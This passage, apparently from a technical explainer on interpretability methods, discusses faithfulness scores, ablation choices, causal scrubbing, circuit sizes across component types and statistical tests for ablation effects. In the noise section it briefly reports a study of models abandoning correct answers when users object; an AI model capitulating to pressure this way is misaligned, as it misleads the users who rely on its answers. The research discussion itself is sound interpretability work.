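Or we can calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages:

(3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

The first method also averages 75% and 200%, but it weights each prompt by the intact model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. Wang and colleagues used this method, averaging the logit differences before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher scores on the same IOI results.

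Averaging the differences before computing a percentage is usually safer, and Arora and colleagues also define their normalised score this way. If the percentages are averaged instead, a few prompts with tiny denominators can dominate the result. If the intact difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. If the intact model slightly prefers the wrong name, with a difference of −0.1, and the circuit prefers the right one by 0.9, the prompt scores −900%. More prompts may not help, because a larger sample is likely to include even smaller denominators. If the intact differences are spread continuously across zero, the average percentage generally does not converge to a stable value.

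However, averaging first can hide errors that cancel. In the two-prompt example, the circuit's difference is too low by 1 on one prompt and too high by 0.5 on the other. The absolute errors sum to 1.5, a third of the total intact difference of 4.5. Because the errors partly cancel, the score is 89%, which makes the circuit appear to miss only 11% of the model's behaviour.

Scores for the IOI circuit also vary widely between prompts. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators probably explain those scores, but they can't easily explain the spread among more typical prompts, where the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. A plot of the circuit's logit difference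 against the intact model's, with one point per prompt, would show both without any division.

The metric can also change the conclusion. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses the right name 96% of the time but recovers only 58% of the normalised logit difference. The circuit favours the right name by a much smaller margin than the full model does.

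### A model whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so we can't tell which version of the test is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

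The compiled model has two layers, but it uses only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's attention head. The head reads from the MLP block and directly from the input, but it uses the direct connection only to get each character's position. Does this connection belong to the circuit?

Setting the connection to zero removes the head's information about positions, and the model fails. Resampling the connection from another input changes nothing, because position 3 has the same encoding whatever character is there. Mean ablation should also have no effect if we calculate a separate mean for each position. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

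This difference affected an earlier comparison of methods that search for circuits automatically. Conmy and colleagues treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling. None of them fully recovered those edges. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to search for edges directly, and compared the results of all three with the edges needed under resampling. All three recovered the circuit perfectly on this program and on another that reverses a sequence, which suggests that the earlier failures were partly due to using zero ablation to define the correct answer.

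### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so no circuit is optimal for a set of prompts alone. They recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should only choose the right name, given that a name comes next.

In the compiled model, the head uses positional information from the input connection, but the connection carries no useful information that varies between inputs. These facts are compatible, and anyone who reads the program can verify both. The claim that the connection "belongs to the circuit" seems to change its truth only because it doesn't specify whether we mean that the head uses the connection at all or that it gets useful input-dependent information through it. Specifying this removes the disagreement, so the example doesn't make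 faithfulness relative in any troubling sense.

Miller and colleagues' conclusion explains less of the IOI results, though. By their account, mean and resample ablation both delete the information that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. The two methods should therefore define the same task, but they give different scores. Using more prompts to estimate a mean doesn't change the task either, and the order of averaging changes nothing inside the model. Ablating nodes tests a different circuit from ablating edges, and Miller and colleagues agree that researchers who describe a circuit as edges at particular positions should test those edges at those positions.

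The choice of dataset for the mean also matters more than the choice between zero and mean ablation. A mean over IOI prompts preserves the signal that a name comes next, while a mean over ordinary text would mostly remove it, much as zero ablation does, but with less risk of inserting a value the model never produces. Describing a test as "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete without specifying the dataset used for the mean.

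Faithfulness scores seem relative to the procedure mostly because claims about them leave out details of that procedure. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error. Describing the procedure precisely makes a score reproducible, but a replacement value can still distort the computation in the rest of the model and give a correct circuit a low score.

### Causal scrubbing: from the claim to the ablation

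Researchers can derive an ablation from the claim they are testing instead of choosing one by convention. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts with a precise hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. It then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

In the method's introductory example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of those conditions holds. Component C plays no role. This implies two kinds of replacement:

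- A's activation can come from any input that gives the same answer to A's question. The first numbers of (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both greater than 3, so A's activations on these inputs should be interchangeable.
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 6, the first kind of replacement can expose the mistake. On the input (5, 0, 7), the network outputs "false". Replacing A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) changes the output to "true", although the hypothesis implies that the output should stay the same.

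The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that is important under the hypothesis, it draws a random input that has the same hypothesised value as the current input, then repeats this for the parts that feed into that one. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis get their activations from an unrestricted random input. The researchers average the network's performance over many such runs, and a large drop from the intact network's performance is evidence against the hypothesis.

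An ordinary complement ablation changes only the components outside the circuit, so even a perfect score doesn't show what the circuit's parts represent. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what they represent, but only by checking which inputs are interchangeable, so it can't rule out every false hypothesis. For example, it can't distinguish "A is active when the first number is greater than 3" from "A is active when the first number is 3 or less", because both divide the inputs into the same two groups.

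In causal scrubbing, a component is unimportant if the network does not depend on which of the component's values goes with which input, though it may depend on their usual range. If "unimportant" meant that the network never uses the component's output at all, the output could be replaced with enormous numbers. Causal scrubbing uses resampling because it preserves the range and breaks the connection to the input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the variation, so they test a slightly different network.

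### Why the weight-sparse circuits fell short

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, show how difficult this standard is to meet. They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when they replaced everything else with its mean over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss, and one string-closing circuit had only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

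Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. To test whether activations with the same meaning were interchangeable, they forced each node to take one of only two values. This worked for some tasks but not in general. The test is too strict in some cases, because one node they could interpret had three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Causal scrubbing also requires that an irrelevant node can take any value from the training data, and early results suggested that circuits perform much worse under this condition than under mean ablation.

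They give two reasons for using the mean anyway. The first is that its errors should mostly make a circuit look worse. An atypical average can affect the result only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and then it should hurt performance more often than improve it.

Patching from matched prompts also misses part of the computation. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and each pair of prompts uses the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name intact everywhere, so a circuit can score well without the nodes that copy the name. In early experiments, this kind of patching made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were less satisfactory. Resampling can therefore be more lenient than mean ablation when the other input is a matched prompt, and stricter when it is a random piece of training data.

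The argument that errors will mostly do harm is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance but much weaker for one found by a search, because the search keeps any accidental effects that help. Drori tested this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), which replicates the weight-sparse method on simple English sentences. One task was to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's with "she". Drori then changed the answers to "is" for men and "when" for women, which makes no sense as English. The search still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The need for a larger circuit is mildly reassuring, but a good score evidently doesn't show that the model itself performs the task.

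A second experiment used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun had to match the first name. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed through a shortcut, by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the resulting circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits had used the shortcut, although the full model clearly didn't rely on it.

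Part of the problem came from layer normalisation, which scales up whatever signal remains after an ablation, as it does in self-repair. When most of the model has been removed, a few weak contributions can therefore produce a confident answer. Fixing the normalisation at its values from the intact model led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

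Drori mostly used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, so these results don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful but would have required around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Both methods reward the search for finding a small circuit with a low loss, so testing the circuit on a kind of prompt that the search never used, as Drori did, is a useful check with either one.

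### Removing almost every edge

Testing a smaller circuit means replacing more of the model's values. Senthil Kumar takes this further by training models to concentrate a behaviour into fewer edges. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's predictions. It keeps each cut only if task accuracy and perplexity on other text stay within set limits. Across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits had 3 to 1,976 edges. In 30 of 32 cases, they were smaller than the circuits found by the strongest search method that doesn't use training.

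Each removed edge takes the value it has on a matched prompt with a different answer. When Senthil Kumar switched to mean ablation, some circuits stopped working entirely. The paper gives three examples from the task of completing Python documentation. The share of edges kept is relative to the size of each model's full graph.

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy under mean ablation |
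|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

The model chooses among four argument names, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. An accuracy of 0.00 suggests that the ablated model systematically favoured a wrong name rather than merely losing the information it needed.

The extra training may have adapted these circuits to one kind of replacement, but that can't fully explain their sensitivity, because circuits from untrained searches were similarly sensitive when they removed a comparable share of the edges. The untrained circuits that remained faithful under other kinds of ablation generally kept most of the model. Senthil Kumar considers this consistent with circuits becoming more sensitive as more edges are removed.

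Arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a component reads from 100 earlier ones, and switching from matched-prompt values to means shifts each replaced input by 0.1 in an independent random direction. Replacing 10 inputs typically produces a total shift of about 0.1 × √10, or 0.3. Replacing 98 produces a shift of about 1.0 and leaves only two inputs carrying the original signal. If the shifts all point the same way, the totals are 1.0 and 9.8. But three circuits from different models can't establish the trend. A better test would keep one model and task fixed, add edges back in order of importance, and measure accuracy under each kind of replacement at every circuit size.

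Senthil Kumar accordingly limits the claim about circuit size to replacement from matched prompts. The edge counts don't imply that a circuit would still work if everything outside it were set to zero.

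## Comparing attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons

Researchers usually measure a circuit's size by counting its components, which treats an attention head and an MLP block as equal units. In GPT-2 small, a head has about 197,000 weights and an MLP block has about 4.7 million, 24 times as many. A neuron has only 1,536 weights, half for reading from the residual stream and half for writing to it. Removing ten MLP blocks deletes about 47 million weights and most of the model's 36,864 neurons, compared with about 2 million weights for ten heads.

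The three units also differ in the directions in which they can write to the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. An MLP block can write in any direction, a head only within a 64-dimensional subspace, and a neuron only along one fixed line.

The relative size of MLP and attention blocks depends on whether we count parameters or attention heads. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that attention heads can replace an MLP block. In GPT-3, the MLP blocks have twice as many parameters as the attention blocks, but replacing them this way would take 500 times as many heads as the attention blocks contain.

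### Putting different components on one scale

Suppose removing a particular MLP block from GPT-2 small raises the loss by 0.24, and removing a particular head raises it by 0.02. The block's output has an average norm of 40, and the head's has an average norm of 2. Removing a typical MLP block raises the loss by 0.20, and removing a typical head raises it by 0.001.

| Measure | MLP block | Head |
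|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Rise per million weights | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rise per unit of output norm | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Rise minus the typical rise for its type | 0.04 | 0.019 |
| Rise divided by the typical rise for its type | 1.2 | 20 |

The block ranks higher on two measures and the head on three. The raw rise is the right measure for deciding which of the two to remove with the least harm. But it depends on how we group components, because treating a layer's 12 heads as one attention block would give a different comparison.

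The rise per weight is useful for shrinking a model. But dividing by size assumes damage grows in proportion to the amount removed, and ablation effects often aren't additive. It is safer to remove sets with equal numbers of weights and compare the damage directly.

Dividing a component's ablation effect by the norm of its output measures how strongly the rest of the model depends on each unit of that output. This can identify a component that writes little, but in a direction that later layers use heavily. However, a component may influence the model by having a large output, and dividing by the norm then removes part of the effect we wanted to measure.

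A matched random control is a randomly chosen set of other components, with the same number of each type as the set being tested. Comparing the two sets shows whether the tested set is unusual for components of those types. It can't show which type matters more, because both sets contain the same mix of types.

### Removing attention blocks and MLP blocks

In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed attention blocks or MLP blocks from several models without retraining them. They scored each block as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it, and removed the blocks with the lowest scores. The table shows the models' average loss across eight benchmarks, in percentage points. The numbers of weights are calculated from the models' dimensions.

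| Model | Blocks removed | Weights removed (billions) | Points lost | Points lost per 1% of speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 MLP | 1.4 | 16.9 | 2.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 attention | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 MLP | 1.7 | 6.3 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16 attention | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8 MLP | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 attention | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
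| Llama-2-70B | 40 attention | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.05 |

When eight blocks of either type are removed from Mistral-7B, MLP blocks look over 30 times as important as attention blocks. But MLP blocks have more weights, and the gap narrows when the same number of weights is removed from each type. In Llama-2-13B, removing MLP blocks then does three times as much damage as removing attention blocks. In Llama-2-70B, where eight MLP blocks have as many weights as roughly 37 attention blocks, removing either does about the same damage. We can't make this comparison in Mistral-7B, because eight of its MLP blocks have more weights than all 32 of its attention blocks combined.

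For the same speedup, removing attention harms performance much less than removing MLP blocks. He et al. measured speed on 2,048-token prompts with 2,048-token outputs. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, while an MLP block takes the same amount, so removing attention would save less time on shorter texts.

The comparison also depends on how well the score works for choosing blocks of each type. Removing eight whole layers from Mistral-7B left an average accuracy of 58.6%, higher than the 53.4% left after removing eight MLP blocks alone. The researchers chose the two sets separately, so the score may have led them to a bad set of MLP blocks. Attention blocks may also lower accuracy when they run without the MLP blocks that normally accompany them.

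The score largely reflects output norm. For a block whose output is at right angles to the stream, the score is 0.11 if the output is half as long as the stream and 0.005 if it is a tenth as long. He, Sun and colleagues later attributed the redundancy of attention partly to its small outputs (*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, 2026). They found the same redundancy in randomly initialised models, which have not learned to use attention for anything. Low scores can therefore come from the architecture, so they are not evidence that a trained model has learned to do without attention. The benchmark results are better evidence because they directly measure the damage from removal.

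Other studies of generative models report similar results. *ShortGPT* (2024) reports that removing the last layer's attention block from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, while removing that layer's MLP block raised it to 12.35. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), removing a third of the attention blocks from Llama-2-13B lowered average performance by 1.8%. In *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B kept over 95% of its performance after 12 of its 32 attention blocks were removed.

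Removing a few more attention blocks than that can badly hurt performance. When He and colleagues went from removing 12 attention blocks to 16 in the similar Llama-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 38.2%. Their benchmarks are also mostly multiple choice, so they could miss damage to long written solutions, where removing even a single head can be disastrous.

*ElastiFormer* (2024) reports that skipping more MLP blocks degraded Gemma-2-2B faster than removing more attention heads did. But these units are unequal, since an MLP block in this model has about 36 times as many weights as a head. The result would therefore probably hold even if attention mattered more per weight. The rate of decline also differed between mathematics and code.

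The order can reverse in dense retrieval models, which turn a text into a single vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. According to *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025), attention is more critical in these models than in generative ones, and retrieval remains effective after removing MLP blocks. The paper's explanation is that attention has to carry information from the rest of the text to the final token. The models were trained further after the removal, so the result partly reflects which removals training can compensate for.

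### Removing both over the same layers

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared MLP and attention blocks while looking for an internal signal that could warn of factual errors as a model writes. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions that the models could answer. They set the outputs of the MLP blocks, the attention blocks or both to zero over the same seven-layer windows, starting at layer 8 and moving up four layers at a time. The signal is the resulting fall in a token's log-probability. The last column shows the average signal for factual tokens minus the average for function words such as "the".

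| Removed | Factual signal | Gap between factual and function words |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 9.588 | 9.851 |
| Attention | 3.859 | 7.055 |
| Both | 8.437 | 9.815 |

A signal of 9.588 means that the answer's probability typically falls by a factor of about 15,000, compared with about 47 for attention. Ryu and colleagues take this difference as support for using MLP blocks in their method.

The two columns probably average over different tokens. If they covered the same ones, the attention row would imply a signal of 3.859 − 7.055 = −3.2 for function words. Removing attention would then multiply the probability of function words that the model itself had written by about 24, which is hardly possible if it already gave most of them a high probability. So there is no single figure for the gap between attention and MLP blocks. The attention value is 40% of the MLP value in the first column and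 72% in the second. An MLP block in these models has at least four times as many weights as an attention block, so attention has the stronger signal per weight in both columns.

Removing both types gives a weaker signal than removing the MLP blocks alone. This may be partly because the answer's probability can't fall much further. Llama-3.1 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so an ablation that turned a certain answer into an even guess among all of them would give a signal of 11.8. This limit could explain why removing attention as well adds nothing, but not why the signal gets weaker. The heads in the window may explain that. When only the MLP blocks are removed, the heads keep writing to the stream, but they read from a stream unlike any in training. Removing both types removes the heads' output too. This could also be why Mistral-7B did better without eight whole layers than without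 eight MLP blocks.

### Circuits that mix heads and MLP blocks

Li and Subramani built component-level and neuron-level circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used the same six tasks for both: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. The component-level circuits are made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of these units. The neuron-level circuits are made of individual MLP neurons, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

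For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every unit's effect on the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then calculated three quantities:

reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the task circuit) / intact accuracy

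specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The control is a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type. Suppose a model's accuracy on a task is 90% when intact, 72% after the control units are removed, and 27% after the task circuit is removed. Necessity is (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5. Removing the task circuit lowers accuracy by 90 − 27 = 63 points. If removing other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy on this task by 60 points on average, the specificity gap is 63 − 60 = 3 points.

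Li and Subramani estimated effects with EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods multiply a gradient by the change in a unit's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, while RelP treats attention patterns and other non-linear steps as fixed.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
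|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

When circuits are found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's component-level circuit damages a task about as much as ablating its own. Neuron-level circuits are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole. The results follow the same pattern under mean ablation, so they don't depend on setting activations to zero.

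However, the component circuits cover much more of the model than the neuron circuits do. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG component circuits contain roughly 19 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and therefore most of the model's neurons. The neuron circuits for the same model contain 2,242 neurons on average, about 1% of the total. Removing most of a model's neurons would probably ruin its performance on any task. The neuron-level gap also shrinks as circuits grow, from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG when the researchers keep the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%. Some of the difference in specificity must therefore come from how much of the model they removed, not from the kind of unit.

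High reuse is also less informative when a circuit includes nearly every MLP block. If each prompt's circuit were a random choice of 24 of the 26 blocks, each block would appear in about 92% of the circuits, so all 26 would enter the task circuit and reuse would be 100%. If each circuit were instead a random 10% of neurons, reuse would be zero, because almost no neuron would appear in half of the prompt circuits. The 3.9% reuse for neurons is therefore low, but higher than chance would produce.

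A control drawn from outside the circuit can match its number of units of each type only if the circuit contains no more than half of the units of each type. The addition circuit that EAP-IG finds in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks, so none are left for the control. The circuit's measured necessity may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

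RelP's circuits for Gemma 2 2B contain only about 4 to 11 MLP blocks, which leaves enough blocks outside the circuit for a proper control. Their average necessity is 0.11, compared with 0.47 for EAP-IG's circuits in the same model, and their specificity gap is 13.1 points versus 0.4. The circuits differ in other ways, but the larger gap suggests that heads and MLP blocks can be more specific than the overall EAP-IG figure implies. In the two Llama models and Qwen3-4B, though, RelP's component-level gaps are close to zero.

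Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks share from those that belong to only one. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was an exception. When its exclusive components were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

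For the same task, the attribution methods EAP-IG and RelP identify largely different units as important. Their circuits have a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared units divided by the number in at least one circuit) of 0.23 at the component level and 0.16 at the neuron level. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have a similarity of 0.56 at the component level, so changing the attribution method can alter a component-level circuit more than changing the task does.

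### Neurons as the unit

Arora and colleagues make the best case for working with neurons. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked the MLP neurons with RelP, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their means. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is a tiny share of the model's more than 450,000 neurons, especially since the study counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units. But they ablated only MLP neurons, so attention heads could still carry information from the subject to the verb, and the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons can do the task without them.

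In the same study, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP block's output vector. Each neuron's activation passes through its own non-linear function, which makes individual neurons more likely to have separate roles. The output matrix then spreads each neuron's contribution over thousands of output coordinates, so preserving one neuron's contribution may require keeping a large share of them. The number of parts that seem necessary in the same block can therefore be small or large, depending on whether we divide it into neurons or output coordinates.

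Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the group for Texas made the model name capitals of other states, but changing the group for the general idea of a state didn't alter the top answer. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. That is strong evidence about this neuron, though the researchers chose it because it had the highest attribution score in its group.

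These results are compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found, because the tasks differ. Every agreement sentence depends on the same distinction between singular and plural, while each IOI prompt has its own names. A circuit chosen by majority vote leaves out neurons that respond to particular names, so removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani saw this more directly with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features shared by most IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. The features the model depends on therefore vary with the prompt.

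The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits and just as specific. This doesn't show that features are ten times as efficient, because the researchers kept 10% of all neurons for each prompt, but only 10% of the features whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. There were far fewer such features than neurons to start with. Arora and colleagues compared how well circuits performed at each size and found that, with RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of features trained on MLP outputs.

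### Can one ranking cover all types?

The ranking can depend on the estimator even when the model, task and units are the same. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit and 19% of the RelP circuit. A researcher who used only one of these methods could be confident but wrong about which component type contributes most to the task.

The way we divide up the model also affects the ranking, so better estimates would not fully solve the problem. Suppose an answer requires both a head and an MLP block, so that each has a Shapley value of ½. If we split the block into two halves that are both required, the head and the two halves each have a value of ⅓, although the model is the same. If we split the block into 99 required neurons, the head's value falls to 1/100.

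Ranking different types of component together is meaningful when the purpose supplies a common unit, such as the number of blocks removed or the memory saved. He et al. ranked attention and MLP blocks in one list and removed those with the lowest scores. The first 14 blocks removed from Mistral-7B, and the first 18 from Llama-2-13B, were all attention blocks. This worked better than removing only one type, and Llama-2-13B kept 90% of its MMLU performance after losing 31 blocks. The list suits someone who wants to remove as many blocks as possible. The order might be different for someone who wants to save memory, because an MLP block has twice as many weights as an attention block in Llama-2-13B and more than four times as many in Mistral-7B.

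## Noise: telling an ablation effect from chance

Researchers measure an ablation effect on a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a somewhat different number. The result can vary for several reasons, even if the model and the ablation method stay the same:

- Some prompts depend on a component more than others do, as the wide spread of IOI scores between prompts showed.
- Resample ablation draws its replacement values at random.
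- A model that samples its words can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- A search for important components may select different ones if it uses different data.
- The largest of many noisy effects is usually large partly by luck.

### One layer and 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly (70%), but only 130 (65%) when one of its layers is removed. Removing the layer turns 16 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. If the model always picks its most probable token, the drop of 5 points is exact for these 200 questions, but the drop on other questions of the same kind is uncertain.

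The standard error estimates how far a sample's result typically falls from the result on unlimited data. To calculate it, we score each question 1 if the ablation broke the answer, −1 if it fixed the answer, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.05 and the average squared score is 22/200 = 0.11, so

paired standard error = √((0.11 − 0.05²)/200) = 0.023

or 2.3 points. If we ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate groups of 200 questions, we would get

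unpaired standard error = √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35)/200) = 0.047

This is twice as large because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as noise, although both runs used the same questions.

With pairing, the drop is 2.2 standard errors from zero. If the ablation were as likely to fix an answer as to break one, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so the drop passes a 5% test. Without pairing, the figure would be 28%. However, the 3% figure is slightly too low because only 22 answers changed. An exact test, McNemar's test, calculates the probability that 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 6. That probability is 5.2%, so the result is borderline even before we consider the other layers.

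Pairing changes the standard error of a difference but not its size. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. For Qwen2.5-14B, it reports overall rates of 19.5% and 18.8% for two kinds of objection, a difference of 0.7 points. In a paired comparison of 339 questions, the model switched to a wrong answer only after a plain objection on 33 questions and only after an emotional one on 10. That is a difference of (33 − 10)/339, or 6.8 points, so the two comparisons must cover different outcomes or different questions. The paper instead presents this as a case where the overall rates mislead.

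### Resampling questions, and a negative control

In the same study, Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes cases where the model gives in from cases where it keeps its answer. They then ablated that direction by removing the stream's component along it at every layer, and tested the model on questions they had not used to find the direction.

Each question appeared with several kinds of objection, and results for the same question tend to be similar. If the four results for each question were always identical, 600 results from 150 questions would be worth only 150 independent results. A standard error that treated all 600 as independent would be half as large as it should be.

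Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this with a bootstrap over questions. To bootstrap 150 questions, we draw 150 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. We keep all the results for each drawn question and recalculate the effect. Aamir and Bin Adil repeated this 2,000 times to get a 95% interval.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 17.8% to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 points (interval 1.2 to 8.3). The negative control was to ablate a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that had predicted the model's behaviour too poorly to pass a preset threshold. There the rate fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. The paper concludes that the effect in the larger model comes from removing a specific mechanism rather than from disturbing the model in general.

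The control is weaker than this suggests, because its interval includes a fall of 4.8 points. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 2.7, so there isn't good evidence that they differ, even if only one is statistically significant. The control also uses a different model, so removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would better test whether any similar disturbance has the same effect.

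### The largest of many effects

Suppose the layer in our example was one of 32 that the researcher removed one at a time. If none of the removals affected average accuracy, we would still expect 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 of them to appear significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so ours is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Our layer's effect is clearly not significant at this threshold. With 22 changed answers, the exact test would reach significance only with a split of at least 19 to 3. If the ablation kept breaking and fixing answers at the same rates, about 430 questions would be enough to reach significance.

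Choosing the largest effect also exaggerates its size. Suppose removing any one of the 32 layers changes 22 answers, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The average effect of removing a layer is then zero, but the largest drop would typically be nearly 5 points, about the same as in the example. Measuring the chosen layer again on new questions gives an unbiased estimate. These corrections matter little for very large effects, such as the 60–80% losses in mathematics performance from removing a critical layer.

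The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when the tests share the same questions, because their results tend to be correlated. Aamir and Bin Adil used an alternative when they searched up to 1,920 attention heads per model for signs that the model was about to give in. They shuffled the outcomes within each question 200 times and recorded the best head's score each time. To pass, a head had to beat 95% of these best scores. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best of 336 heads scored 0.742, where guessing gives 0.5. The threshold from the shuffled data was also 0.742, so no head exceeded it.

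The method would also work for layer ablation. We could take each question's score of 1, 0 or −1 for every layer, reverse the signs for the same random half of the questions in all 32 layers, and record the largest average drop in any layer. Using the same half would preserve the relationships between the layers' scores.

### Repeating the whole search

Searching for a set of components involves many more choices than picking one layer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, repeated their entire search on data with randomly swapped labels.

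The researchers study Pythia-410M, a model with 384 attention heads. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, a mixture of B and C, followed by 50 copies of A and then a choice between "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers measure how much the difference between the two words' logits changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, and they call this change the count effect.

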